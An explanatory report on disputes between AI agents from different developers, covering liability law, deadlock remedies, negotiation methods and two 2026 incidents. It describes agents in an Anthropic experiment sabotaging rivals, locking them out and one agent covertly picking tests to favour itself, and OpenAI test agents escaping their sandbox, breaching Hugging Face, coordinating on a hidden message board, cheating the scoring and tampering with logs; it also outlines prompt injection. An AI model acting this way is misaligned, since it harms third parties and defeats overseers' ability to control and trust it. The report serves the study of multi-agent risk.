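# Resolving conflicts between AI agents built by different developers

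## What a conflict between two companies' agents is, and what settling it takes

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions by itself, such as running code, sending messages or paying for goods. Companies use agents for internal work such as programming and office tasks, but agents from different companies now also trade, negotiate, share computers, and sometimes damage each other's systems. When an interaction between them goes wrong, nobody controls both agents. Each company can correct or switch off its own agent, but has to persuade, pay or sue somebody to get anything done about the other one.

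A company that needs server hardware might give a purchasing agent a budget and have it find the machines and agree a price. The supplier might have a sales agent that quotes for such orders and closes them. The two agents could run on models from rival AI companies. The buying side of this arrangement already exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, within fixed limits. When the study came out in August 2026, people still negotiated for the suppliers.

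### Who stands behind an agent

Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from other uses of a language model by a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step (such as a search, a message or a payment) and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. A single prompt with a single answer does not count as an agent because it has no loop.

Up to three parties are behind that loop. The developer built the model or the agent. The operator runs the agent for some purpose. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" in the same way. One company can be all three, as when an AI laboratory runs its own coding agent on its own code. In the server purchase, they could easily be three separate companies, with an AI company developing the model,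 a procurement-software firm operating the agent as a paid service, and the buyer as the principal. The supplier's agent may have three other parties behind it, so one order can involve six companies.

Six may be an undercount. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, adds the firms that collect training data, adapt a model to a narrower task or build the surrounding software, possibly in several countries. The company that can most easily stop an agent is often badly placed to explain it. In the paper's example of a hospital's diagnostic system, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at any moment but may have had little say in its design, while a data firm far removed from patients may have shaped it substantially.

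### Deadlock, collusion and direct harm

Suppose the purchasing agent is instructed to issue an order only after the delivery date is confirmed, and the sales agent is instructed to confirm a date only after receiving an order. Each waits for the other, so they are deadlocked and the servers never arrive, even though both agents are following their instructions and both companies want the sale.

Collusion is coordination between agents, with or without messages, that harms outsiders. Suppose the buyer has a second supplier, and the two suppliers' sales agents quote for its orders each month, each instructed to maximise its own company's margin. Each agent can see what the other charged last time, and after a while both stop undercutting, at the buyer's expense. This is an unusual kind of conflict because the agents involved cooperate with each other. The Law Commission raises the possibility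 that competitors' agents could collude without the knowledge of the companies that deployed them.

Direct harm occurs when an agent causes loss or damage to somebody's money, data or systems. For example, a supplier's quotation might contain a line of text that the purchasing agent treats as an instruction to reveal its own spending limit. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and an outside attacker may have planted the line without the supplier's knowledge. Poor record-keeping can also cause direct harm. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises partway through several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the seller can already be allocating stock before anyone at the buyer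 finds out.

Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures among agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. They define it precisely as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, which means another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition.

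The two schemes agree about collusion but classify other cases differently. A deadlock over servers is close to miscoordination if both sides want the deal done, but it is conflict in the narrow sense if each agent is holding out for better terms. The two can look identical from outside. Direct harm mostly belongs under conflict, but it can also come from incompetence or a security hole, which Hammond and colleagues treat separately as risk factors. The visible event seems the better starting point for settling disputes, because an engineer or judge who arrives afterwards can see that an order stalled or that money left an account, but may never learn what either agent was pursuing. "Conflict between agents", as a company's lawyer would ordinarily use the phrase, covers deadlock, collusion and harm.

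Whether agents share a goal still helps predict which conflicts will fade as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink, because agents with the same goal can talk and have no reason to lie to each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

Miscoordination was easy to produce in weaker models. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one on American driving rules, under which cars yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers built in the clash deliberately, so the failure rate can't be used to predict how often commercial agents would clash. But the models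 clashed because each followed its own side's rules, and that can happen in commerce too. Reid and colleagues expect the same trouble from form fields such as "deadline" or "authorised", which two companies' agents can both fill in correctly while meaning different things.

Agents can still conflict when each serves its principal faithfully. If the buyer and the supplier disagree about who should pay for a late delivery, their agents will bring that disagreement into the negotiation. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents, each aligned with its own principal, can together produce disastrous results even when their objectives are very similar.

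### Where one company's control ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum of common governance that binds the agents involved.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a buyer might use one agent to choose servers and another to pay for them. The buyer sets both agents' instructions and permissions, and can halt the whole arrangement without anyone else's approval.

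Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents that follow shared rules, which the organisations either agree among themselves or accept as a platform's terms. If the buyer and the supplier meet on an online marketplace, each still governs only its own agent, but the marketplace can impose message formats, keep a common log or delay large transactions. The shared rules can also specify in advance how to resolve disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies a common framework.

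Open environments have no such framework. The purchasing agent finds a sales agent on the public internet, perhaps through an agent protocol (published message formats and rules that let agents from different makers interact), and nobody vouches for either. Even finding the principal can be hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies in this tier to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile.

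A company can drop from the first tier to the third without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern and never tested against.

A company's controls end at its own boundary. The buyer has no access to the sales agent's design, settings or current state, and each side's logs, identity checks and monitoring stay separate unless somebody connects them. Once the purchasing agent has committed to the servers, the buyer cannot undo the commitment alone. It needs the supplier's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, "all operating at human or legal speed", as Reid and colleagues put it. The agents' developers are in a similar position. Hammond and colleagues suggest that they may need to test their agents together before release, and note that commercial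 secrecy could get in the way.

The tiers are based more on reasoning, simulation and conversations with industry than on actual disputes. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept their outward-facing agents to narrow tasks under strict limits, and few companies publish their failures.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

"Agent" has an older, different meaning in law. The American definition quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) requires the consent of two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Software does not agree to anything, and according to *Operational Agency* (2026), current law treats AI as property, with no rights or duties of its own. The Law Commission says that in England and Wales nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant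 has to find a person or company to hold responsible.

This does not make the server deal void. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that statutes already validate contracts that electronic agents form. It predicts that a court would treat an AI agent as the instrument of whoever deployed it and hold the deployer bound, because the deployer configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on the deployer's behalf. The prediction concerns a government department, but the reasoning also applies to a buyer that gives its agent a company account.

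The law may not always hold someone liable. Hammond and colleagues warn that if neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. The Law Commission calls such cases liability gaps, though it gives a reason to expect fewer of them than one might fear. A negligence claimant need not show that the defendant could have foreseen exactly how the harm came about, and even a small risk can count as foreseeable. But a company that took all reasonable care would still escape liability.

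English lawyers have since been more confident. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on unintended harms drafted for it by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's central conclusion is that existing law can generally deal with such harms without a new regime for AI. That is an expert prediction about what judges will do. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, points out in its note on the statement, *FutureProof* (2026), that there is little case law on the subject so far.

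Some scholars would rather make the agent itself answerable. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal to give agents limited legal personhood, so that they could enter contracts and take responsibility for their conduct. The best argument for it, from *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), is that an owner can plead that it neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, or can disappear and leave an "orphan" agent still trading. But personhood alone would not help the server supplier much, because an agent with no money could not pay a judgment. The Law Commission discusses the idea as a radical option and says present systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. For now, the parties to a dispute between two agents are the people and companies behind them.

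### Six questions about any dispute

The same six questions can help compare ways to settle such disputes, whether the problem is an overspending agent, a misdirected internet route or a contested card payment. The $20,000 server order shows what each question means.

1. Who notices? Here it is probably the buyer's staff, perhaps when the invoice arrives. Collusion is harder to spot, because the suppliers profit from it and the buyer sees only a price. Noticing may take somebody with a view of many orders at once, such as the marketplace or a regulator.

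2. Who can stop it at once? Each company can halt its own agent, and neither can recall a completed order alone. A marketplace could hold every deal for a cooling-off period. In open environments, Reid and colleagues find no single operator able to halt a failure that spreads across shared systems, and it is unclear what legal cover an operator would have for the interruption if it tried.

3. What evidence survives? The buyer's records show when its agent checked the limit, and the supplier's records show when the agent accepted the price. Without common identifiers, nobody can reliably join the two. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company cryptographically sign its own records. A signature does not prove that the recorded event happened, but it does commit the signer to that version.

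4. Who decides? The adjudicator is whoever has authority to settle the matter, which may be a person, an institution or a program. Escalation is the route there: from the agent to its operator, then to the other company, a neutral body, and finally a regulator or a court. On the marketplace, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's own dispute process.

5. What makes the decision bind? A ruling needs something behind it, such as an enforceable contract, the threat of expulsion from the marketplace or the powers of a court. All of these work on companies. Dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and where nobody ties identities to principals, it can come back under a new one.

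6. Who bears the cost? The buyer typed the wrong limit, the operator's software read the limit only once, and the supplier relied on an acceptance that looked valid. Hammond and colleagues mention joint and several liability, a doctrine under which a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties and leave that party to pursue the others. It helps only after somebody has established which companies were responsible for which agent, and with six or more of them behind a single order, that may be the expensive part.

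## Agents with incompatible tasks on one computer: Anthropic's 2026 experiment

Agents that share a computer can come into conflict because their tasks are incompatible, even when their principals have no quarrel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a fourth, which ran a Python program. Each copy had to rewrite that program in a different language, for example one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first no agent knew about the others. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the test 120 times for each model. The company got the idea from behaviour it had observed in real use.

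Every model turned hostile. The agents treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. Anthropic reports that this happened "quickly" but doesn't say when the first hostile act occurred. The sabotage then became automatic and harder to trace. Agents left programs running that repeatedly shut down their rivals' software, disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's, and wrote malicious code that copied itself. In many runs, one agent ended the fight by removing the others' access to the server.

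Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. The results depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs were settled by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

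The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. In some of its runs, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked out other agents before reaching any agreement, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. If the agents belonged to different companies, the lockout would itself be an incident, even if they later agreed to a truce. The month before, OpenAI's agents had caused real harm of this kind by breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

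Anthropic reports changing only the model between runs, so the experiment can't show whether a warning, a rule or a message channel would have prevented the fight. When the agents reached a truce, they first recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They then apologised in notes left on the server, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that a truce requires the ability to consider what the other agents are trying to do and to judge when to stop and defer to a person.

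In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute by comparing the program's performance in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. In one case, the Rust agent privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, reminding itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks. The contest stopped the fighting, but if each agent had worked for a different client, two clients would have lost the rewrite they asked for under a rule that no client had approved.

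### What the result implies for rival developers

All the agents came from one developer, so the result is only indirect evidence about how rival developers' agents would behave. Copies of one model tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. When a Mythos 5 agent offers a truce to other copies of itself, they are therefore likely to accept. Another developer's agent might accept too, or it might use the pause to take over the server.

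Anthropic also ran every machine, so it could halt all three agents and read all their records, including their reasoning. If the agents belonged to two companies, each company would have only its own agent's records, and it would be hard to establish who did what if one agent disguised its software as the other's. When the agents in the experiment asked for a human, one person could decide for all of them. Two companies would each send their own person, and those two people might have the same disagreement as their agents.

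Running many agents on shared systems does not by itself cause conflict. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Those agents shared one goal, and one company was in charge of them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence about other developers' models. It simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers, each with an agent, who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The agents could message each other, and could also cancel or shrink each other's jobs. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and zero for its Opus 5. Each group ran on a single model,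 so the study did not test what happens when an agent that never overrides others shares a budget with one that does so several times per run, though the first agent could lose its jobs. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so an operator that measures only output may have little reason to train it away.

Separate agents achieved less than a single agent even when they did not interfere with each other. With Opus 5, the groups achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. The larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted.

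### A price loop between two booksellers

A simpler conflict loop arose in 2011, when two independent companies' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, to $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the programs' rules by tracking the prices. About once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, slightly undercutting it, and the rival's program then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it had no copy of the book and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in.

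If the second seller's price is P, the first seller sets its price to 0.9983P, and the second then sets its price to 1.270589 × 0.9983P, or about 1.2684P. Each round therefore raises the price by 26.8%. The recorded prices fit this pattern. The higher price was $2,198,177.95 on 8 April, and ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.78, which gives the peak of $23.7 million reached on 18 April. A book that started at $100 would have needed 52 rounds to reach that price.

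A price cap in either seller's program would have stopped the climb. A $200 cap on the first seller's price would have held the second's at $254.12, and the same cap on the second would have held the first's at $199.66. A human check would also have worked, because two weeks of daily rounds raise the price of a $100 textbook to about $2,800, which anyone at either company would have noticed. On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the second seller's program lowered its price to $134.97 in response.

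One seller could end this loop alone because it lost nothing by stopping. No customer was going to pay millions for the book, and the programs, unlike colluding agents, were not coordinating to raise prices. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent that stopped first left the server to its rivals, so a cap on one side would have ended the fights by making that side give up the server.

An agent that holds back can lose out even without sabotage. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that limited its requests while the others did not would probably have got fewer jobs accepted, so only whoever ran the queue could have set an effective limit.

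### Deadlock and its four conditions

Agents can also get stuck without attacking each other. Suppose two companies' agents are updating a shared server. Agent A has locked the database and needs the only installation slot to finish, but Agent B holds that slot and needs the database. Engineers represent this with a wait-for diagram, which has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. Here, one arrow runs from A to B and another from B back to A, forming a closed loop in which neither agent can proceed.

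In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani identified four conditions that hold in every deadlock. Removing any one of them prevents deadlock.

1. Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource. If A and B could both use the database at once, B would finish and free the slot. But sharing is safe only while nobody is changing the data, so designers cannot remove this condition for every resource.

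2. Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. Designers can instead require each agent to request everything at once, and to start only when it has everything. A would then get both the database and the slot, or neither. The drawback is that resources may sit idle for long periods.

3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource from an agent before it has finished. Designers can instead make an agent that meets a refusal give up what it holds and ask again for everything. This suits resources that an agent can easily put down and pick up again, such as processor time. It suits a half-finished database update badly, because the work may be lost.

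4. Circular wait: each agent in a closed chain waits for the next. Designers can number the resources and have every agent take them in ascending order. If the database is 1 and the slot is 2, B has to ask for the database before it can take the slot. It waits with nothing in its hands, and A finishes. The same rule works for any number of agents. Whoever holds a resource can only be waiting for one with a higher number, so the numbers keep rising along the chain and it can never return to its start.

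The fourth remedy would also free the stalled server order, if the two companies agreed that the delivery date always comes first.

A system can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. Coffman and colleagues describe a program that records the resources each task holds and has requested. It looks for a task that could finish with the resources now free, assumes that the task finishes and returns what it holds, and repeats the search until it finds no more such tasks. Any tasks left are deadlocked, and the system can cancel the ones whose cancellation would do the least harm. One company can do this on its own machines, but two companies would have to disclose what their agents hold and let something outside their control cancel an agent's work.

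Language models do not reliably avoid deadlock by themselves. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested them on a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, everyone waits forever. When the agents acted at the same time and could not exchange messages, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and those on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random.

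None of Gemini's 20 runs deadlocked when an extra paragraph of instructions had odd-numbered agents reach left first and even-numbered agents reach right first. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlocks, but a single round barely helped, with 87% of runs still deadlocking. The models are older and the samples small, but the cause is clear enough. Identical agents do the same thing at the same moment, and anything that makes them differ breaks the pattern. Agents from different developers might therefore deadlock less often on a puzzle like this than copies of one model, though Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test mixed groups.

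### Why a priority rule needs someone to set it

The ordering rule worked because the researchers wrote it into every agent's instructions. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had no such rule. They avoided deadlock because an agent with administrator rights could take the server from the others at any time, so Coffman's third condition did not hold. But nothing specified which agent was entitled to take the server, so they kept taking it back from one another.

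Databases often solve this with timestamps. In one standard scheme, the system stamps every transaction with its starting time. If an older transaction needs something that a younger one holds, the system cancels the younger one and restarts it later with its original timestamp. If a younger transaction needs something that an older one holds, the younger one waits. The arrows in the wait-for diagram then always point from younger to older, so they cannot form a loop. Because a cancelled transaction keeps its original timestamp, it eventually becomes the oldest and gets its turn.

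Now suppose the two transactions belong to different companies, and each company timestamps its own. A's agent starts at exactly 10:00:00. B's agent starts three seconds later, but B's clock is five seconds slow and records 09:59:58. According to the records, B came first, so A must give way. Nobody has lied here, though B could also have entered an earlier time deliberately. Even with accurate clocks, the companies would still argue about whether a transaction starts when the client gives the instruction, when the agent launches or when the agent first touches the server. If the launch counts as the start, each company has a reason to launch agents early to hold a place.

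Even if both companies agree that B came first, somebody has to cancel A's work. Inside a database, the software that issues the timestamps also cancels the work. Between companies, A can refuse, and B can force the cancellation only if it has access to A's systems, which leads to the same kind of fight as in Anthropic's experiment. The rule therefore needs a party that both companies accept to issue the timestamps and enforce the result, such as the owner of the shared server or a marketplace whose terms both have signed.

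A second simulation by Paliskara and colleagues shows how much a common priority order can help. Four users each wanted a software change accepted before a deadline, but there was not enough testing capacity for all four. With separate Opus 5 agents, the accepted changes were worth 81% of the best possible total, compared with 92% for a single agent serving everyone. The result rose to 97% when the researchers gave all the agents the release manager's priority order and added a lead agent whose first message dropped the last change on the list. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without the lead. But the order came from one release manager, and two rival companies usually don't share a release manager.

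### Negotiation, mediation or a formula

A priority rule gives one side everything it asked for. Many conflicts, including most over money or capacity, allow a compromise, and the companies then have to choose a method for finding one. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, compared three methods on a simulated electricity network with two diesel generators, three solar units and two batteries.

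One agent tried to limit costs, and the other to keep reserves for an emergency. Both ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers chose an evening hour when grid electricity was expensive. The cost agent wanted to run the generators at 600 kilowatts and draw 337.5 kilowatts from the batteries. The resilience agent wanted the generators off and the batteries charging at 337.5 kilowatts. Neither had to disclose the calculation behind its position, which would matter to companies with trade secrets.

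In bilateral negotiation, the two agents exchanged offers directly. In structured mediation, a third language-model agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In procedural deconfliction, an ordinary program collected the proposals and calculated compromises with a fixed formula. It started at the midpoint of the two opening proposals. In each later round it computed a weighted average, in which an agent's weight was the distance from its opening proposal to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent that had moved halfway towards the compromise got a weight of 2, and one that had not moved got a weight of 1. The next compromise was therefore closer to the proposal of the agent that had conceded more. If the agents had not agreed after ten rounds, the program's last average became the decision.

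Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times and scored the result for each agent from 0 (its worst possible outcome) to 1 (its best).

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural deconfliction | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods gave both agents a better result than the midpoint, which splits every difference evenly, because the agents had different priorities. The batteries mattered more to the cost agent than the generators did, so it gave up most of the diesel power and kept some of the battery power.

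Bilateral negotiation was the most efficient, with results on the Pareto frontier. In the one run per method that Poudel and colleagues traced in detail, it reached agreement in five rounds, compared with nine for mediation. But its results varied most from run to run and often favoured one side. The researchers found that more structure made outcomes more consistent and fairer, but somewhat less efficient. The evidence for fairness is weaker than that for consistency, because they judged fairness from a plot of individual runs, and in the averages, mediation has the widest gap between the two agents.

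The formula's main advantage for a dispute between companies is that it always produces a decision. In the traced run, the agents failed to agree within ten rounds because the resilience agent would not let the batteries discharge and conceded less and less. The program then imposed its last average, whereas two agents negotiating without it would have had no default decision.

That worked because one research team wrote both agents' instructions. In the published instructions, the team told the cost agent that it would be excluded from future consideration if the agents failed to agree within ten rounds. A rival company would write its own agent's instructions and could tell it to open with an exaggerated demand. The formula measures each concession from the opening proposal, so it would give that agent more weight for giving up things it never wanted.

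## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was the developer, operator and principal of every agent involved, so Hugging Face had only one company to look for. Even so, the two companies didn't discover that OpenAI's agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended.

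OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers; nobody at OpenAI had a quarrel with the company. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had removed some of the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but a research model it never intended to release did most of the damage.

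### How the two companies found each other

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and the on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
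| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, take it offline and resume testing two days later | |
| 10–13 July | The test continues | Agents break in and spread through production systems |
| By 16 July | | Staff detect the intrusion, shut the agents out and disclose it, without knowing who made the agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | |
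| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contact Hugging Face and stop the test | Staff confirm that the intruder had taken the same credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its role | |

The agents first compromised Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, and the intrusion ended on 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the first compromise, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the agents were probably OpenAI's. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of a server to having administrator access across several groups of servers, according to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

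The delay inside OpenAI was longer. About 45 days before the intrusion began, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Thirteen days before it began, on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

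According to a lawsuit that Bot Mutiny describes, outside investigators found that the agents made no attempt to notify humans, although some of them called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. By contrast, the agents that reached a truce in Anthropic's experiment asked for a person to step in. OpenAI's agents had a way to resolve conflicting actions among themselves on their message board, but they did nothing similar to resolve their conflict with Hugging Face.

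OpenAI and California, which has since sued it, describe the discovery differently. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July came first, but that alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, an attack the report treats as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. On either account, the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face did not set off an alarm at OpenAI.

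### What a way to trace the agents would have changed

On 17 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch about the intrusion, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it. OpenAI's systems held the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used to store files. The companies compared this evidence on 20 July, and it clearly matched.

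If Hugging Face had been able to identify the operator on Monday 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped the test a week earlier. That would probably have prevented the attack of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Hugging Face could also have asked OpenAI for records and whether anyone meant to use or sell what the agents took. Because it didn't know who the operator was, it had to prepare for an ordinary criminal, so it reported the intrusion to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

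Tracing alone would have done little to shorten the intrusion. The agents spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face detected them early the following week at the latest. Stopping them during the weekend would have required faster detection as well as tracing. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

Some kinds of tracing would also have failed. These agents would have evaded a rule requiring them to state their operator's name in each message, because they worked through other people's accounts and public web services. An operator could record all traffic leaving its network and search the record at another company's request, but OpenAI's agents left by a route that its controls did not cover. A directory of whom to call about a given server might have been more useful, because Hugging Face's investigators found an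 OpenAI server name, though the benefit would depend on how early they found it.

### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted language models to help reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers it did not name. The analysis required submitting the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker sending the same material.

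The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, and it finished in hours work that the company would normally expect to take days. OpenAI's agents had been running without the filters that OpenAI applies to its commercial models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to fend off an attack by one of them, and argued that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

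By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defensive work. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun reconstructing it without OpenAI's help. The programme would have been more useful if Hugging Face had joined before the attack.

In a conflict between AI companies, the company that controls a defender's tools may also turn out to be the one whose agents attacked it. If the filters had let its requests through, Hugging Face might have sent its evidence, including live credentials, to OpenAI before either company knew they were in a dispute. Hugging Face said one benefit of the open-weight model was that none of this data left its own systems.

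### Who established the facts

Each company began by investigating itself. Hugging Face published a longer account on 27 July, after its first disclosure, and OpenAI contributed to it. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings about what the agents had done in both companies' networks. CrowdStrike was also one of the experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so outsiders have less reason to trust its work than they would an investigation done for both companies.

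METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, according to the METR text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators state that, apart from the cases they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This makes them the most independent source on the agents' behaviour, though six days is short for an incident of this size.

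OpenAI's July statement described models determined to find the test's answers, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives a different account of what the agents wanted. It reports that they had a method for cheating on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, partly through attempts to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board during the week under review. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that roughly 700 took part in the attacks on Hugging Face. If agents may alter the records of their own conduct, an operator's logs are weak evidence in a dispute unless the operator keeps a copy that the agents cannot reach.

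On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The models used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly, and it told JFrog about the flaws that the agents had found in a JFrog software product. According to the August report, an agent also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal confirmed that the platform itself was not compromised.

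Later disclosures described other incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that an OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number alone is a poor guide to severity, because it could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a company. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to supply details of all the incidents it knew about, so outsiders cannot yet tell which ones were serious.

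### Hugging Face asks for $100 million but does not sue

On 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said publicly that he had asked OpenAI's executives for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had also asked them to release the agents' traces, the records of what the agents did, so that researchers could study them. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that neither demand was a lawsuit.

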